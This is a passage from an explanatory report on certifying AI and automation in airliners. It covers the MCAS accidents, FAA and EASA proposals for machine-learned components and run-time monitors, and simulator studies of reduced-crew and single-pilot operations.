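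MCAS took the angle of attack from only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. It could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds. A pilot could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still read high five seconds after the pilot released the switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed pilots would recognise and counter it. It reasoned that repeated commands would be no worse than one, because a pilot would trim out each of them. Certification rules allow a single failure to cause a major condition but not a catastrophic one. If Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond less reliably, the design would have needed a second sensor.

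Boeing also left MCAS out of the crew manual, with the FAA's agreement, and pilots moving from the previous 737 needed only computer-based training. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived an FAA group about when MCAS could operate. That group was responsible for training requirements, so it decided what pilots needed to know without a fact on which the design's safety depended.

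On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who trimmed less effectively. The aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. A different crew had faced the same fault on the previous flight, switched off the electric stabiliser trim and landed safely.

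Boeing and the FAA responded by telling pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 received false sensor values soon after take-off. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't move the stabiliser with the manual wheel. They turned the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people aboard died.

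| Assumption about the pilots | What happened |
|---|---|
| They would recognise the fault as a runaway stabiliser | The movement stopped and restarted, while the false sensor also set off a stall warning and speed and altitude alerts |
| They would respond within about four seconds | A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, according to a US House committee |
| They could trim out each command | The Lion Air captain did so repeatedly, but the first officer did not keep up |
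| The standard procedure would end the problem | The Ethiopian crew began it but couldn't trim by hand at high speed |

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser but did not reproduce the other alerts that a failed sensor would cause, so the test pilots did not face the several confusing symptoms that the airline crews did. Indonesia's investigators cited the assumptions about pilot response, the reliance on one sensor and the missing information in the manuals. They also cited faults in the sensor's repair and in the airline's maintenance records.

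Authorities worldwide grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to return to service in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, activates only once each time the angle gets too high, and can't move the stabilizer further than a pilot can counter with the control column. Pilots now train in a simulator for MCAS failure.

### What the law and guidance changed

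In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose to the FAA the details and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a command from the crew. An AI co-pilot that takes over by itself would clearly be such a system. Section 115 of the Act covers safety assessments, and the FAA says its 2024 guidance carries out Congress's instruction to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

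Under that guidance, an applicant whose safety case relies on the crew has to verify that the system provides the indication in all relevant conditions, that pilots will recognise it, and that they can reasonably be expected to complete the necessary action in time. The applicant must also consider what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If that action is unrealistic, the applicant has to change the task or the system.

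Manufacturers are working on the same problem. The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) sent its *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) to the American, European, Canadian and Brazilian authorities.

The guidance still does not assign pilots a failure rate. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. If the indications are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the crew takes the corrective action.

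### May a pilot count as a safety barrier?

Aircraft certification could hardly work without some credit for pilots' ability to handle failures. Engines fail far more often than once in a billion hours, but these failures rarely cause accidents because the aircraft can keep flying and the crew knows what to do. Pilots also handle situations that no designer foresaw. If the safety analysis ignored what pilots do, many ordinary failures would count as catastrophic and no manufacturer could meet the target.

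Critics object that once reviewers accept that pilots will respond, the analysis treats that response as certain. The FAA concedes in its automation framework that traditional methods of assessing failures don't consider the range of pilot behaviour.

Suppose an AI makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 flight hours, and the aircraft crashes unless a pilot catches it. If the analysis assumes that pilots always catch the error, it might count as major, and the AI would then meet the target. If pilots actually miss one error in 100, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times the limit of one crash in a billion hours. Pilots could miss no more than one error in 10,000 for the aircraft to meet that limit.

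Nothing in the research on monitoring suggests that people are that reliable. Three crews faced the MCAS fault in airline service, and one landed safely. That sample is far too small to give a rate, but it shows that crews do not always recover from the fault.

The testing formula also shows how much credit a developer could realistically prove. To show with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than one error in 100, a developer would need about 300 trials without a miss. Each trial would need a crew that wasn't expecting the failure, so testing a single scenario would take about 300 crews, which would be expensive but possible. Showing that crews miss fewer than one error in 10,000 would take about 30,000 crews, which isn't feasible.

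A modest, measured credit therefore seems defensible, though the FAA's guidance doesn't currently provide for one. With a proven miss rate of one in 100, the AI's own dangerous errors would still have to be rarer than one in 10 million hours. Supporting evidence would need to include:

- response times from ordinary airline pilots, including the slowest, and not just from test pilots
- simulations with every alert the real failure would cause, at realistic levels of workload and fatigue
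- trials after long periods in which the AI has worked perfectly
- proof that the aircraft remains recoverable for longer than the slow responders need
- records from service showing that airline crews keep performing as the trials predicted

The pilot's check also has to be independent of the failure it is meant to catch. In the example airliner, a wind sensor that reads 14 knots when the crosswind is 18 would give the AI and the captain's display the same false value. However alert the captain is, the safety case can't count a check of that display as a second barrier unless the displayed wind reading comes from another source.

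## What regulators propose for machine-learned components

Existing certification rules don't account for the errors a learned component makes when nothing is broken. EASA and the FAA are trying to fill that gap, but by late 2026 neither had adopted binding rules written for learned components.

### What has legal force

EASA published its first rule proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb, it contains general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist or cooperate with people. Those systems correspond to Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not responded to them.

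A second proposal will apply the general standards to individual parts of aviation. This is a large job because EASA's terms of reference for the rulemaking cover regulations on pilot licensing, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others.

EASA's concept papers are guidance. Besides Level 3, the proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. EASA took comments on the proposal until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

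Guidance can still matter a great deal to an individual applicant. EASA says that Issue 02 is not definitive guidance, but that the agency may cite it in a certification review item, a document that settles a particular issue in one project. EASA also says it already applies its first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

The FAA's AI roadmap sets out its strategy, but the agency has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing detailed rules. Two relevant industry standards are ARP6983/ED-324, on developing learned components, and ASTM F3269, on restraining complex functions in flight.

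| Document | Kind | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Part 25 and CS-25 | Existing certification requirements | In use, but not written for machine learning |
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA rule proposal | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments |
| Second EASA proposal | Rule proposal for individual domains | Still to come in September |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | EASA guidance | In use since March 2024 |
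| Concept paper, Issue 03 | Draft EASA guidance | Consultation over |
| FAA AI roadmap | Strategy | First version, August 2024 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Industry standard | Draft |
| ASTM F3269 | Industry standard | Published |

### EASA's method, step by step

EASA's approach, which it calls learning assurance, requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well enough on data it wasn't trained on. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the fullest comparison with the American approach. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, so they write as future applicants for certification.

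Suppose a neural network finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilots its position during an approach. Its designers start by declaring the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network is meant to work. These might be daylight, visibility above 3 kilometres and paved runways at least 30 metres wide. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA treats the domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer who can't trace how the network produced an output can still check whether the aircraft was within the declared conditions.

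The designers then classify the system as Level 1A, because it only improves the pilots' information. If a wrong position would be a major failure, the assurance level is C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially accept learned components only at Level C or below. A component doesn't get a lower level just because it is part of a larger system.

Objectives DM-07 and DM-08 deal with data quality, including completeness, accuracy and correct labels. Completeness requires many images. If the domain has five conditions, such as light and distance, and the developers divide each into four bands, there are 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. With 100 test images for each, they need 102,400 labelled images, and some combinations will be rare in real flying. They also have to keep all the images from one approach in the same dataset, because consecutive frames are nearly identical and testing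 the network on one frame reveals little about how it handles new images if it trained on the next.

Developers train the model on the ground and freeze it before it flies. They measure its performance on independent data (LM-02 and LM-05), then convert it to run on the aircraft's computer. If the conversion rounds the model's weights to save memory, LM-06 requires evidence that the rounding hasn't made the model worse. If the developers later change the computer, they must analyse which of these steps to repeat.

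Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified limit on the model's error on new data. Suppose the network misreads 10 of 10,000 independent test images. The developers can then be 95% confident that its true error rate is below about 0.17%, provided that the images are a fair sample of real approaches. A camera taking ten images a second takes 600 in the last minute of an approach, so at an error rate of 0.17% the network would misread about one of them. The system could compare successive images and discard an odd result, but this could miss errors caused by glare, which will probably affect successive images.

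The developers also have to show that the model is stable, meaning that a small change in the input doesn't cause a large change in the output. One way to write this is:

‖f(x + d) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every d with ‖d‖ ≤ r

Here x is an image, f(x) is the network's answer, d is a disturbance no larger than r, and ε is the largest acceptable change in the answer. For example, brightening the image by 2% should not shift the network's estimate of the runway's position by more than a metre. Developers can test this on altered images, but proving it for every possible disturbance is much harder, especially for a large network.

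Objectives EXP-04 to EXP-07 call for checks to continue in service, by monitoring the model's inputs, outputs and confidence. Each check can catch errors that the others miss. For example, the network might output a confidence of 0.98 on a snow-covered runway although its training images contained no snow. An input check could catch this if it compares each image with the training data. An output check could catch a jump of 50 metres in the runway's apparent position between two images.

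Monitoring also continues across the fleet. EASA told Halldale that organisations will have to define performance indicators and detect deviations from them. The model is not allowed to keep learning in flight, so its developers have to retrain it on the ground and introduce the new version through a controlled change.

Research prototypes can lack much of what regulators propose. The UK Civil Aviation Authority reviewed two for the SafeTeam Consortium's *Digital Assistant Implementation and Regulatory Considerations* (2025). One, an assistant for air traffic controllers, could not detect drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, and apparently gave no confidence figures. The other, a cockpit tool that predicts unstable approaches, covered only part of the Airbus A320 fleet and used data from a limited set of airports and airlines. Pilots in focus groups said they usually recognise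 an unstable approach anyway, which limits the tool's usefulness in a way that learning assurance would not address.

### The FAA's approach: existing rules and small steps

The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in August 2024. An advisory committee had recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on the subject, according to FAA (2024) slides. Under the roadmap, applicants use existing rules and methods unless these are clearly inadequate. They begin with narrow functions whose failure would do little harm, and gain experience in lower-risk settings such as experimental aircraft and cargo flights.

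The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which is fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting in operation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's concern that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance". A developer can't use January's test results to show how a system will behave in June if it has changed every day since. Two aircraft with the same system could also diverge, so a pilot who moved between them would get different behaviour from the same controls. The FAA's first approvals will therefore be for fixed models.

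Regulators can apply existing rules to machine-learned components if the safety requirement stays the same and only the evidence changes. That would be consistent with the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, which states that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance." The FAA's 2025 automation framework fits this reading. It classifies tasks by the pilot's role, so a learned flap selector and a hand-coded one would both be supervised automation if a pilot has to monitor them.

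Collins Aerospace has tried the approach with a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computing power. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, and the function is at Level D. Collins described the network's domain, training data and test results. The FAA agreed in an issue paper (the American counterpart of a certification review item) on how such evidence could satisfy the rules.

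Bezzecchi and colleagues present this as proof that existing processes can handle machine learning. The result is encouraging, but one of the three is a Collins employee, and this is about the easiest kind of case, because the older algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any test. No such algorithm exists for recognising a runway in fog, which is why developers use a network for it.

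### The joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324

Aviation authorities usually avoid duplicate work by accepting the same industry standard, as the FAA and EASA did with DO-178C. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on AI in aviation since 2019. Its main product will be numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE.

The draft adds a machine learning stage between developing the aircraft's systems and developing ordinary software and hardware. It groups one or more models and their data processing into a "machine learning constituent", which has its own requirements, data, design and verification. Engineers then implement the constituent under existing standards and check that it still performs as it did after training.

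SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on Draft 7 of the planned standard, describes a first issue that covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, up to Level C, and excludes human factors and information security. The presentation also states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A correct model can still make errors if the requirements allow them. For example, if a requirement permits one misread image in 1,000, a model that misreads one in 2,000 is correct.

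The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee missed its target of June 2026. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Separate reports on human factors and security have the same target date. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

Neither authority has promised to accept the result. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late for its own rulemaking. The FAA's objection is more fundamental: it thinks the draft pays too much attention to how developers build a model and too little to the finished model. It wants evidence on six characteristics:

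- how closely the outputs match the expected ones
- behaviour inside and outside the domain
- the expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

Most of this overlaps with EASA's objectives, so a developer could use many of the same tests for both. The disagreement is over how much the development process counts. Regulators need evidence from both testing and the development process, because a good process can reveal problems that the tests missed, such as thousands of mislabelled training images, but can't make up for a model that fails its tests.

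In June 2026, the FAA and EASA agreed to harmonise approval pathways for advanced technologies, speed up the introduction of automated flight deck systems and hold regular leadership reviews (Ryan, 2026, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*). These commitments don't make one authority's approval of a learned component valid for the other. Bezzecchi and colleagues suggest using the existing US–EU safety agreement for mutual recognition, along with joint pilot projects.

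### Run-time assurance, worked through

ASTM F3269 offers a way to use a component that nobody can fully verify. A simple monitor checks each action the component proposes, much like the safety filter on a neural-network controller discussed under shared control. If the action would break a limit, a switch rejects it and a verified backup takes over.

Suppose the AI in the example airliner may select the flaps by itself. Extending them at high speed could damage them, and retracting them at low speed could stall the aircraft near the ground. The monitor is conventional software with a short table of illustrative limits:

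| Flap setting | Lowest speed, knots | Highest speed, knots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 190 | No flap limit |
| 20 | 150 | 200 |
| 30 | 130 | 170 |

The aircraft is flying at 160 knots with flaps 20, and the AI selects flaps 0. The monitor blocks the selection because 160 knots is below the 190-knot minimum for flaps 0. The flaps stay at 20, which is safe at that speed, and the crew receives an alert.

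The rate at which unsafe selections get through is:

rate of unsafe selections × chance that the monitor misses one

Suppose the AI makes an unsafe selection once in 10,000 flight hours, and a hardware or sensor fault causes the monitor to miss one in 100,000 of those selections. An unsafe selection would then get past the monitor once in a billion flight hours, which meets the target for a catastrophic failure. By the testing formula for failure-free hours, the developers would need to test the AI for about 30,000 flight hours without an unsafe selection, instead of the three billion they would need without a monitor.

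The multiplication is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail when the AI is wrong than at any other time. Suppose 1% of the AI's unsafe selections result from a false airspeed reading that the monitor also uses. The monitor will miss those, so about one unsafe selection per million hours gets through, which is 1,000 times the target rate. A single airspeed fault could then cause a catastrophe, which the rules prohibit.

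Separate sensors, processors and power supplies remove some of the shared causes of failure, but shared assumptions are harder to remove. If the same engineer puts a wrong minimum speed into both the simulator that trains the AI and the monitor's table, the AI and the monitor will be wrong in the same way. The monitor's software also needs a high assurance level, because the figure of one in 100,000 covers hardware and sensor faults but not programming mistakes.

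Even a perfect monitor of this kind can't make the AI act. If the AI never extends the flaps for landing, the monitor has no selection to block, so the crew or a separate alert has to catch the omission.

Under ARP4754B, an independent monitor at assurance Level A can sometimes allow the component it monitors to have a lower level, though not below C. Level C would put the flap AI just within EASA's initial limit. But Bezzecchi and colleagues report that both authorities want a learned component to meet the full rigour of its assigned level, with no relief for being part of a larger system. Much of the value of run-time assurance depends on whether regulators accept an independent monitor as grounds for assigning a lower level.

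### What can be argued for three kinds of component

A fixed vision network fits the proposals best. People can mark the runway in each image, so developers know the correct answer for every test and can state the conditions in which they tested the network. EASA includes a visual landing guidance system as a use case in Issue 02. The hard part is showing that the images include enough of the rare conditions in which errors persist from one frame to the next.

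A reinforcement-learned controller is trained to maximise a reward that its designers chose, rather than to match a correct answer for each moment. If the reward favours smooth flight, the controller might delay a necessary steep climb. Each action also changes the next input, so a small error can lead the aircraft into conditions that the tests never reached. But the limits the controller has to respect, such as speed and height, are easy to write down and monitor, so its developers can make a much better argument for the monitor than for the controller. If they freeze the controller after training, it counts as "learned" in the FAA's terms, even though the first issue of the joint standard doesn't cover its training method.

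Language models are the hardest to bound because a pilot can ask them anything. A developer who buys a model may know little about its training data, and no simple monitor can check whether a paragraph of advice is right. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists language models under hybrid AI, which combines machine learning with reasoning from explicit knowledge. Issue 03 brings them into scope, reportedly with strict limits on how critical their function may be.

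The case for a language-model assistant is strongest when its job is narrow. If it may only find and display passages from the approved manual, conventional software can check that every line matches the original word for word. The assistant might still display the wrong procedure, so the crew has to confirm that the procedure fits the failure. This argument could support a reference tool, but not an assistant that gives the crew instructions in its own words.

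### Are the proposals too weak?

One complaint is that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools and processes for meeting them (*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, 2026). Two companies could both claim to have met objective LM-04 with calculations of very different strength. Some of that freedom is reasonable while the methods are changing, but it leaves a lot to the judgement of individual certification staff. The FAA's case-by-case agreements have a similar drawback, and Bezzecchi and colleagues want both authorities to publish more of what they expect.

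The European Cockpit Association told Halldale that regulators should not give AI systems even limited operational authority in safety-critical settings, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable there. Taken literally, this would rule out the flap AI even with a perfect monitor. The association is right that nobody can inspect a network's reasoning as they can inspect ordinary code. But when a monitor can check every possible output against a simple limit, pilots don't need to understand the reasoning to be safe from a bad selection. The objection is stronger when the AI gives advice, because there is no such limit to check the advice against.

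Issue 03 could also loosen the requirements. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes the idea of a "net safety benefit", which could let an AI that demonstrably makes flying safer qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures. The idea is sensible because a system that prevents more accidents than it causes is worth having. But developers could end up estimating the benefit with the same simulations and assumptions they used to design the system. Data from "shadow operations", in which the AI runs on real flights without affecting them, would be more convincing.

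### Or do they demand too much?

Applicants mostly worry about cost. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who have a commercial interest in cheaper approval, warn that if the FAA and EASA can't agree on a common process, duplicated certification work would probably make machine learning uneconomic in aircraft. Still, the risk is real for small functions, such as suggesting a cruising altitude, because they can't earn back the cost of two separate certification programmes.

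The pace could also be a problem. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 approvals before 2035. If he is right, the Level 2 standards in NPA 2025-07 will have little to apply to for years. But his account is second-hand, and developers are already seeking approval for more capable systems.

The Level C limit draws similar criticism because it excludes learned components from the functions where preventing an error would save the most lives. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) describes great potential for AI in flight control and collision avoidance, but also uncertainty about how to certify it for these functions with confidence.

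Regulators have set the limit close to the highest level that direct evidence can support, which makes it easier to defend than it looks. A large test programme could fly enough failure-free hours to support the target for a major failure (Level C), but not the target for Level B. At higher levels, an independent monitor is the most promising way to make up for the missing evidence, provided the danger can be written as a limit the monitor can check.

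## Replacing a second pilot: the test case of reduced crews

A monitor that checks speed limits can stop an AI from retracting the flaps too early, but it can't tell that a captain is falling asleep or has chosen a closed airport. A second pilot can notice both. An airline that wanted to fly with fewer pilots would have to replace that pilot's work, for part of the flight or all of it:

- In **extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO)**, two pilots are aboard, but during cruise one flies alone while the other rests.
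- In **single-pilot operations (SiPO)**, one pilot flies from take-off to landing, with no other pilot in the cockpit.

On many long flights, airlines now carry extra pilots so that each can rest. Under eMCO, two pilots would take turns resting instead. If one fell ill, the other would still be aboard, though possibly asleep. Under SiPO, a pilot who fell ill could get help only from the aircraft's systems or someone on the ground.

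European rules currently require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aeroplane with more than nine passenger seats, according to *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025). Zon and Roelen wrote the report for a study that EASA commissioned from a group led by the Dutch research centre NLR.

### What the second pilot supplies

The second pilot checks the first one's work throughout the flight. In *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025), pilots described a typical error in which a pilot reads a new heading back to the controller correctly but sets a different one. The controller hears nothing wrong, so the best chance of catching the error at once is in the cockpit.

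The second pilot also shares the work when there is too much for one person. If smoke appears, the crew may have to put on masks and goggles, switch off systems one at a time to see whether the smoke clears, and plan a landing.

If one pilot becomes incapacitated, the other has to notice and take over. Zon and Roelen cite a 1971 experiment in which pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect a colleague's simulated, subtle incapacity. The average was 90 seconds.

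The second pilot's judgement in unforeseen events is the hardest contribution to specify, because no designer can list in advance every case in which it will matter. The second pilot may know an airport better than the first, or see a flaw in a plan because somebody else made it.

### The manufacturers' argument and the pilots' objections

Airbus and Dassault are the manufacturers most closely associated with reduced crews, and some airlines are interested too. The industry's case for eMCO, which Zon and Roelen describe, has roughly five premises:

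1. Automation already does most of the flying in cruise, so one pilot can manage this phase when nothing is wrong.
2. Airlines already leave one pilot alone at the controls during toilet breaks and "controlled rest", a nap of up to 45 minutes.
3. New systems, procedures and training can make up for the absent pilot's checking and help, and can detect incapacity.
4. If something goes wrong, the pilot flying can call the resting pilot back in time.
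5. Resting in turns lets two pilots fly routes that now need more.
6. Therefore airlines can fly those routes with fewer pilots and no loss of safety.

Pilots' associations reject the conclusion. AFM's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reports strong opposition from the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main North American union. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* carries a statement under IFALPA's name that warns against compromising safety for "commercial convenience". Neither side's confidence is strong evidence, since the associations have an interest in protecting jobs and the manufacturers in selling aircraft.

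Controlled rest is a weaker precedent than the second premise suggests, because it lasts at most 45 minutes, while the study expected eMCO periods of 120 to 150 minutes. Manufacturers can fairly reply that a pilot who is alone today has none of the planned support systems, but their argument then depends on systems that are still unproven.

The fifth premise conflicts with the fourth. Zon and Roelen expected little economic benefit because they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' working hours would stay the same. If regulators relaxed those limits for eMCO, a flight could depend on its pilots' rest periods. Pilots in the study feared that waking a colleague early might then mean landing short of the destination. Relaxing the limits would therefore make eMCO profitable, but it would also give a lone pilot a reason to delay calling for help.

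### Nine crews in an A350 simulator

In September 2024, Niedermeier and Buch put nine crews through two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest in a briefing room or coffee bar while the other pilot flew. If called back, the captain could watch and listen but was not supposed to act or join in decisions until 15 minutes after the call, to allow for grogginess after waking.

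In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called four times over about 25 minutes, reporting that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, then in critical condition. Meanwhile, Lisbon, the most obvious place to land, closed because of crosswinds. In the other scenario, one hydraulic system overheated on the way from Munich to San Francisco, and a second began to fail when the captain returned.

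| Result | Ill passenger | Hydraulic failures |
|---|---|---|
| Median mental demand on the pilot flying until the captain took up duties, out of 10 | 3.0 | 7.9 |
| Median mental demand on the same pilot afterwards, out of 10 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| Captains who didn't fully keep to the 15-minute rule | 5 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

Individual ratings varied widely. During the hydraulic failures, two lone pilots rated their mental demand at the maximum of 10, and two rated it at zero. All nine lone pilots handled the failure checklists correctly, but one accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because another warning sounded. Several pilots said the job would have been much harder in an older or less automated Airbus.

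Pilots had more trouble with decisions than with checklists. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion without waiting for the captain to return to duty, and four of those choices later changed. One pilot headed for Lisbon and didn't notice that it had closed until he was explaining his plan to the captain. Other pilots put off the decision until the captain could take part, which used up time when the aircraft needed to land soon.

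The case of the ill passenger also showed how hard it is to decide when to wake the captain. Four pilots called the captain after the first or second message from the cabin. The other five waited for the last one, when a diversion was unavoidable. In the debriefing, crews said more experienced pilots would tend to wait longer. Clear rules would help pilots decide when to call about a warning light, but a passenger's condition has no fixed threshold on which to base such a rule.

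Self-ratings were a poor guide to what pilots had missed. During the hydraulic failures, returning captains gave their own awareness of the situation a median rating of 46.9 out of 70, compared with 32.8 among pilots who had been flying all along. The returning captains may have caught up quickly using the aircraft's status pages, or they may not have known what they had missed.

No crew flew these scenarios with two pilots present throughout, so the experiment can't show how much the captain's absence contributed to the errors. Three crews, for example, calculated their landing distance after the hydraulic failures without counting on reverse thrust, which ruled out the nearer airports and added about an hour of flight. A crew with both pilots present might have made the same choice. Niedermeier and Buch present their results as a way to find hazards, and the sample is too small to measure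 how often those hazards would occur.

### Sleep inertia and the pilot left awake

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and slowed thinking that follow waking. Zon and Roelen report that it can last up to 35 minutes. But after a rapid loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, a person typically has only 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, so a sleeping pilot might have to wake up, understand the problem and put on a mask within 15 seconds.

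Pilots actually slept in a second experiment, which Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) describe in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"*. Crews arrived at an A320 simulator in Braunschweig at three in the morning, and the captain flew while the first officer slept in the cockpit seat. For two crews, the rest period lasted the full 150 minutes, and an engine caught fire 40 minutes after it ended. For three others, the destination airport closed after 67 minutes, so the captain had to wake the first officer, and the fire followed three minutes later.

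| Average result | Full rest period (2 crews) | Interrupted rest period (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| First officer's sleep | 99 minutes | 38 minutes, from two sleepers |
| Fire to first extinguisher | 1.0 minute | 1.2 minutes |
| Fire to second extinguisher | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
| Fire to clearing the warning | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The woken crews were almost as quick at the urgent actions. Much of the gap in the last row comes from one crew that took 11 minutes to clear the warning, which isn't an urgent step. But one of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so his captain did both pilots' work. With so few crews, Fischer and colleagues could not run statistical tests. Also, the two pilots whose sleep they could measure woke from light sleep, and waking from deep sleep is generally worse.

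The pilot who stays awake may be as much of a concern as the one who sleeps. Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The captains had slept only about four hours beforehand and could not use coffee or food to stay alert, so the experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Still, in an emergency, one pilot could be barely awake and the other just waking up.

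Pilots also need the toilet about every two hours on average, according to Zon and Roelen. A lone pilot who had to stay strapped in for 150 minutes might have to wake a colleague just to use it. Shorter rest periods would make this less likely but leave less time for sleep.

### How often pilots become incapacitated

Complete incapacity is rare. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a rate of 0.45 medical cases per 10 million flight hours, which is probably about ten times too low. The same report lists 51 cases in scheduled airline flying in the 1980s. At that rate, 51 cases would take more than a billion flight hours, but US airlines flew only around 100 million in that decade.

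Aviation doctors often use the "1% rule", under which a pilot may fly in a two-pilot crew if the yearly risk of incapacity is no more than 1%. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, this is about one case per million hours. The rule then assumes that about a tenth of a flight is critical, mainly near the ground, and that the other pilot fails to recover the aircraft in one of every 100 cases during that time:

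1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The result is one accident per billion hours, the same figure that certification rules use for a catastrophic failure. The last factor depends entirely on the second pilot. With one pilot for the whole flight, incapacity in cruise is critical too, because nobody else aboard can land. To reach one accident per billion hours, an automatic system would have to detect the incapacity and land safely in all but one of every 1,000 cases.

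In all 51 airline cases of incapacity, the other pilot recovered the aircraft. In charter and similar flying over the same period, 32 cases led to 32 deaths, all on single-pilot flights. These figures come from accident data, which may leave out charter pilots who recovered in time to land, so the real difference may be smaller.

Partial incapacity is far more common. In a survey for the EASA study, pilots reported noticing subtle incapacity in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If that rate applied to eMCO, a lone pilot would be impaired during about one in 200 rest periods of 150 minutes. The survey didn't define "subtle", and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness. Even so, tiredness matters here because a lone pilot may miss signs that a colleague could notice.

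No instrument that Zon and Roelen found can match a colleague at detecting all these conditions. Cameras can measure drooping eyelids, but may not work if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. Software can look for illogical inputs, but only when the pilot is making inputs. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but would discover a sudden collapse after seven and a half minutes on average. A fellow pilot took 90 seconds to notice a subtler problem. Cargo flights may also have no cabin crew.

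### Why EASA paused, and what has happened since

Zon and Roelen concluded that nobody can currently show that eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. The main unresolved problems were incapacity detection, cross-checking and sleep inertia. This does not prove that eMCO is less safe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their planned systems for monitoring pilots or briefing a pilot returning from rest, so the study could judge the concept only with existing cockpits and published technology.

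EASA then paused its work towards allowing reduced crews. It had already said in its January 2025 safety plan that cockpits would need to change first, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what EASA wants before it reconsiders eMCO: systems to manage workload, track the pilot's health and detect security threats, along with automatic safety backups. The British magazine FLYER reports that the European Cockpit Association took the study to mean that the idea had stalled for now.

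Cockpits must therefore become smarter before reduced crews can be reconsidered, and smarter cockpits could also make two-pilot flights safer. For example, an eye tracker that detects a drowsy captain is useful even when the first officer is awake. EASA's proposed AI rules may eventually help manufacturers win approval for such systems, but whether to reduce the number of pilots is a separate decision.

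The US FAA has ended an exemption that for 40 years let one pilot fly Cessna Citation 500-series jets. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption For Cessna Citation 500*, reports that roughly 1,250 aircraft are affected. The case is somewhat relevant to airlines because these small business jets were certified under Part 25, the same rules as airliners. But airlines already had to carry two pilots, and an exemption for jets designed decades ago is weak evidence of what a new cockpit could do. Other small jets, such as the Citation 525 and the HondaJet, are approved for one pilot under the rules for small aeroplanes.

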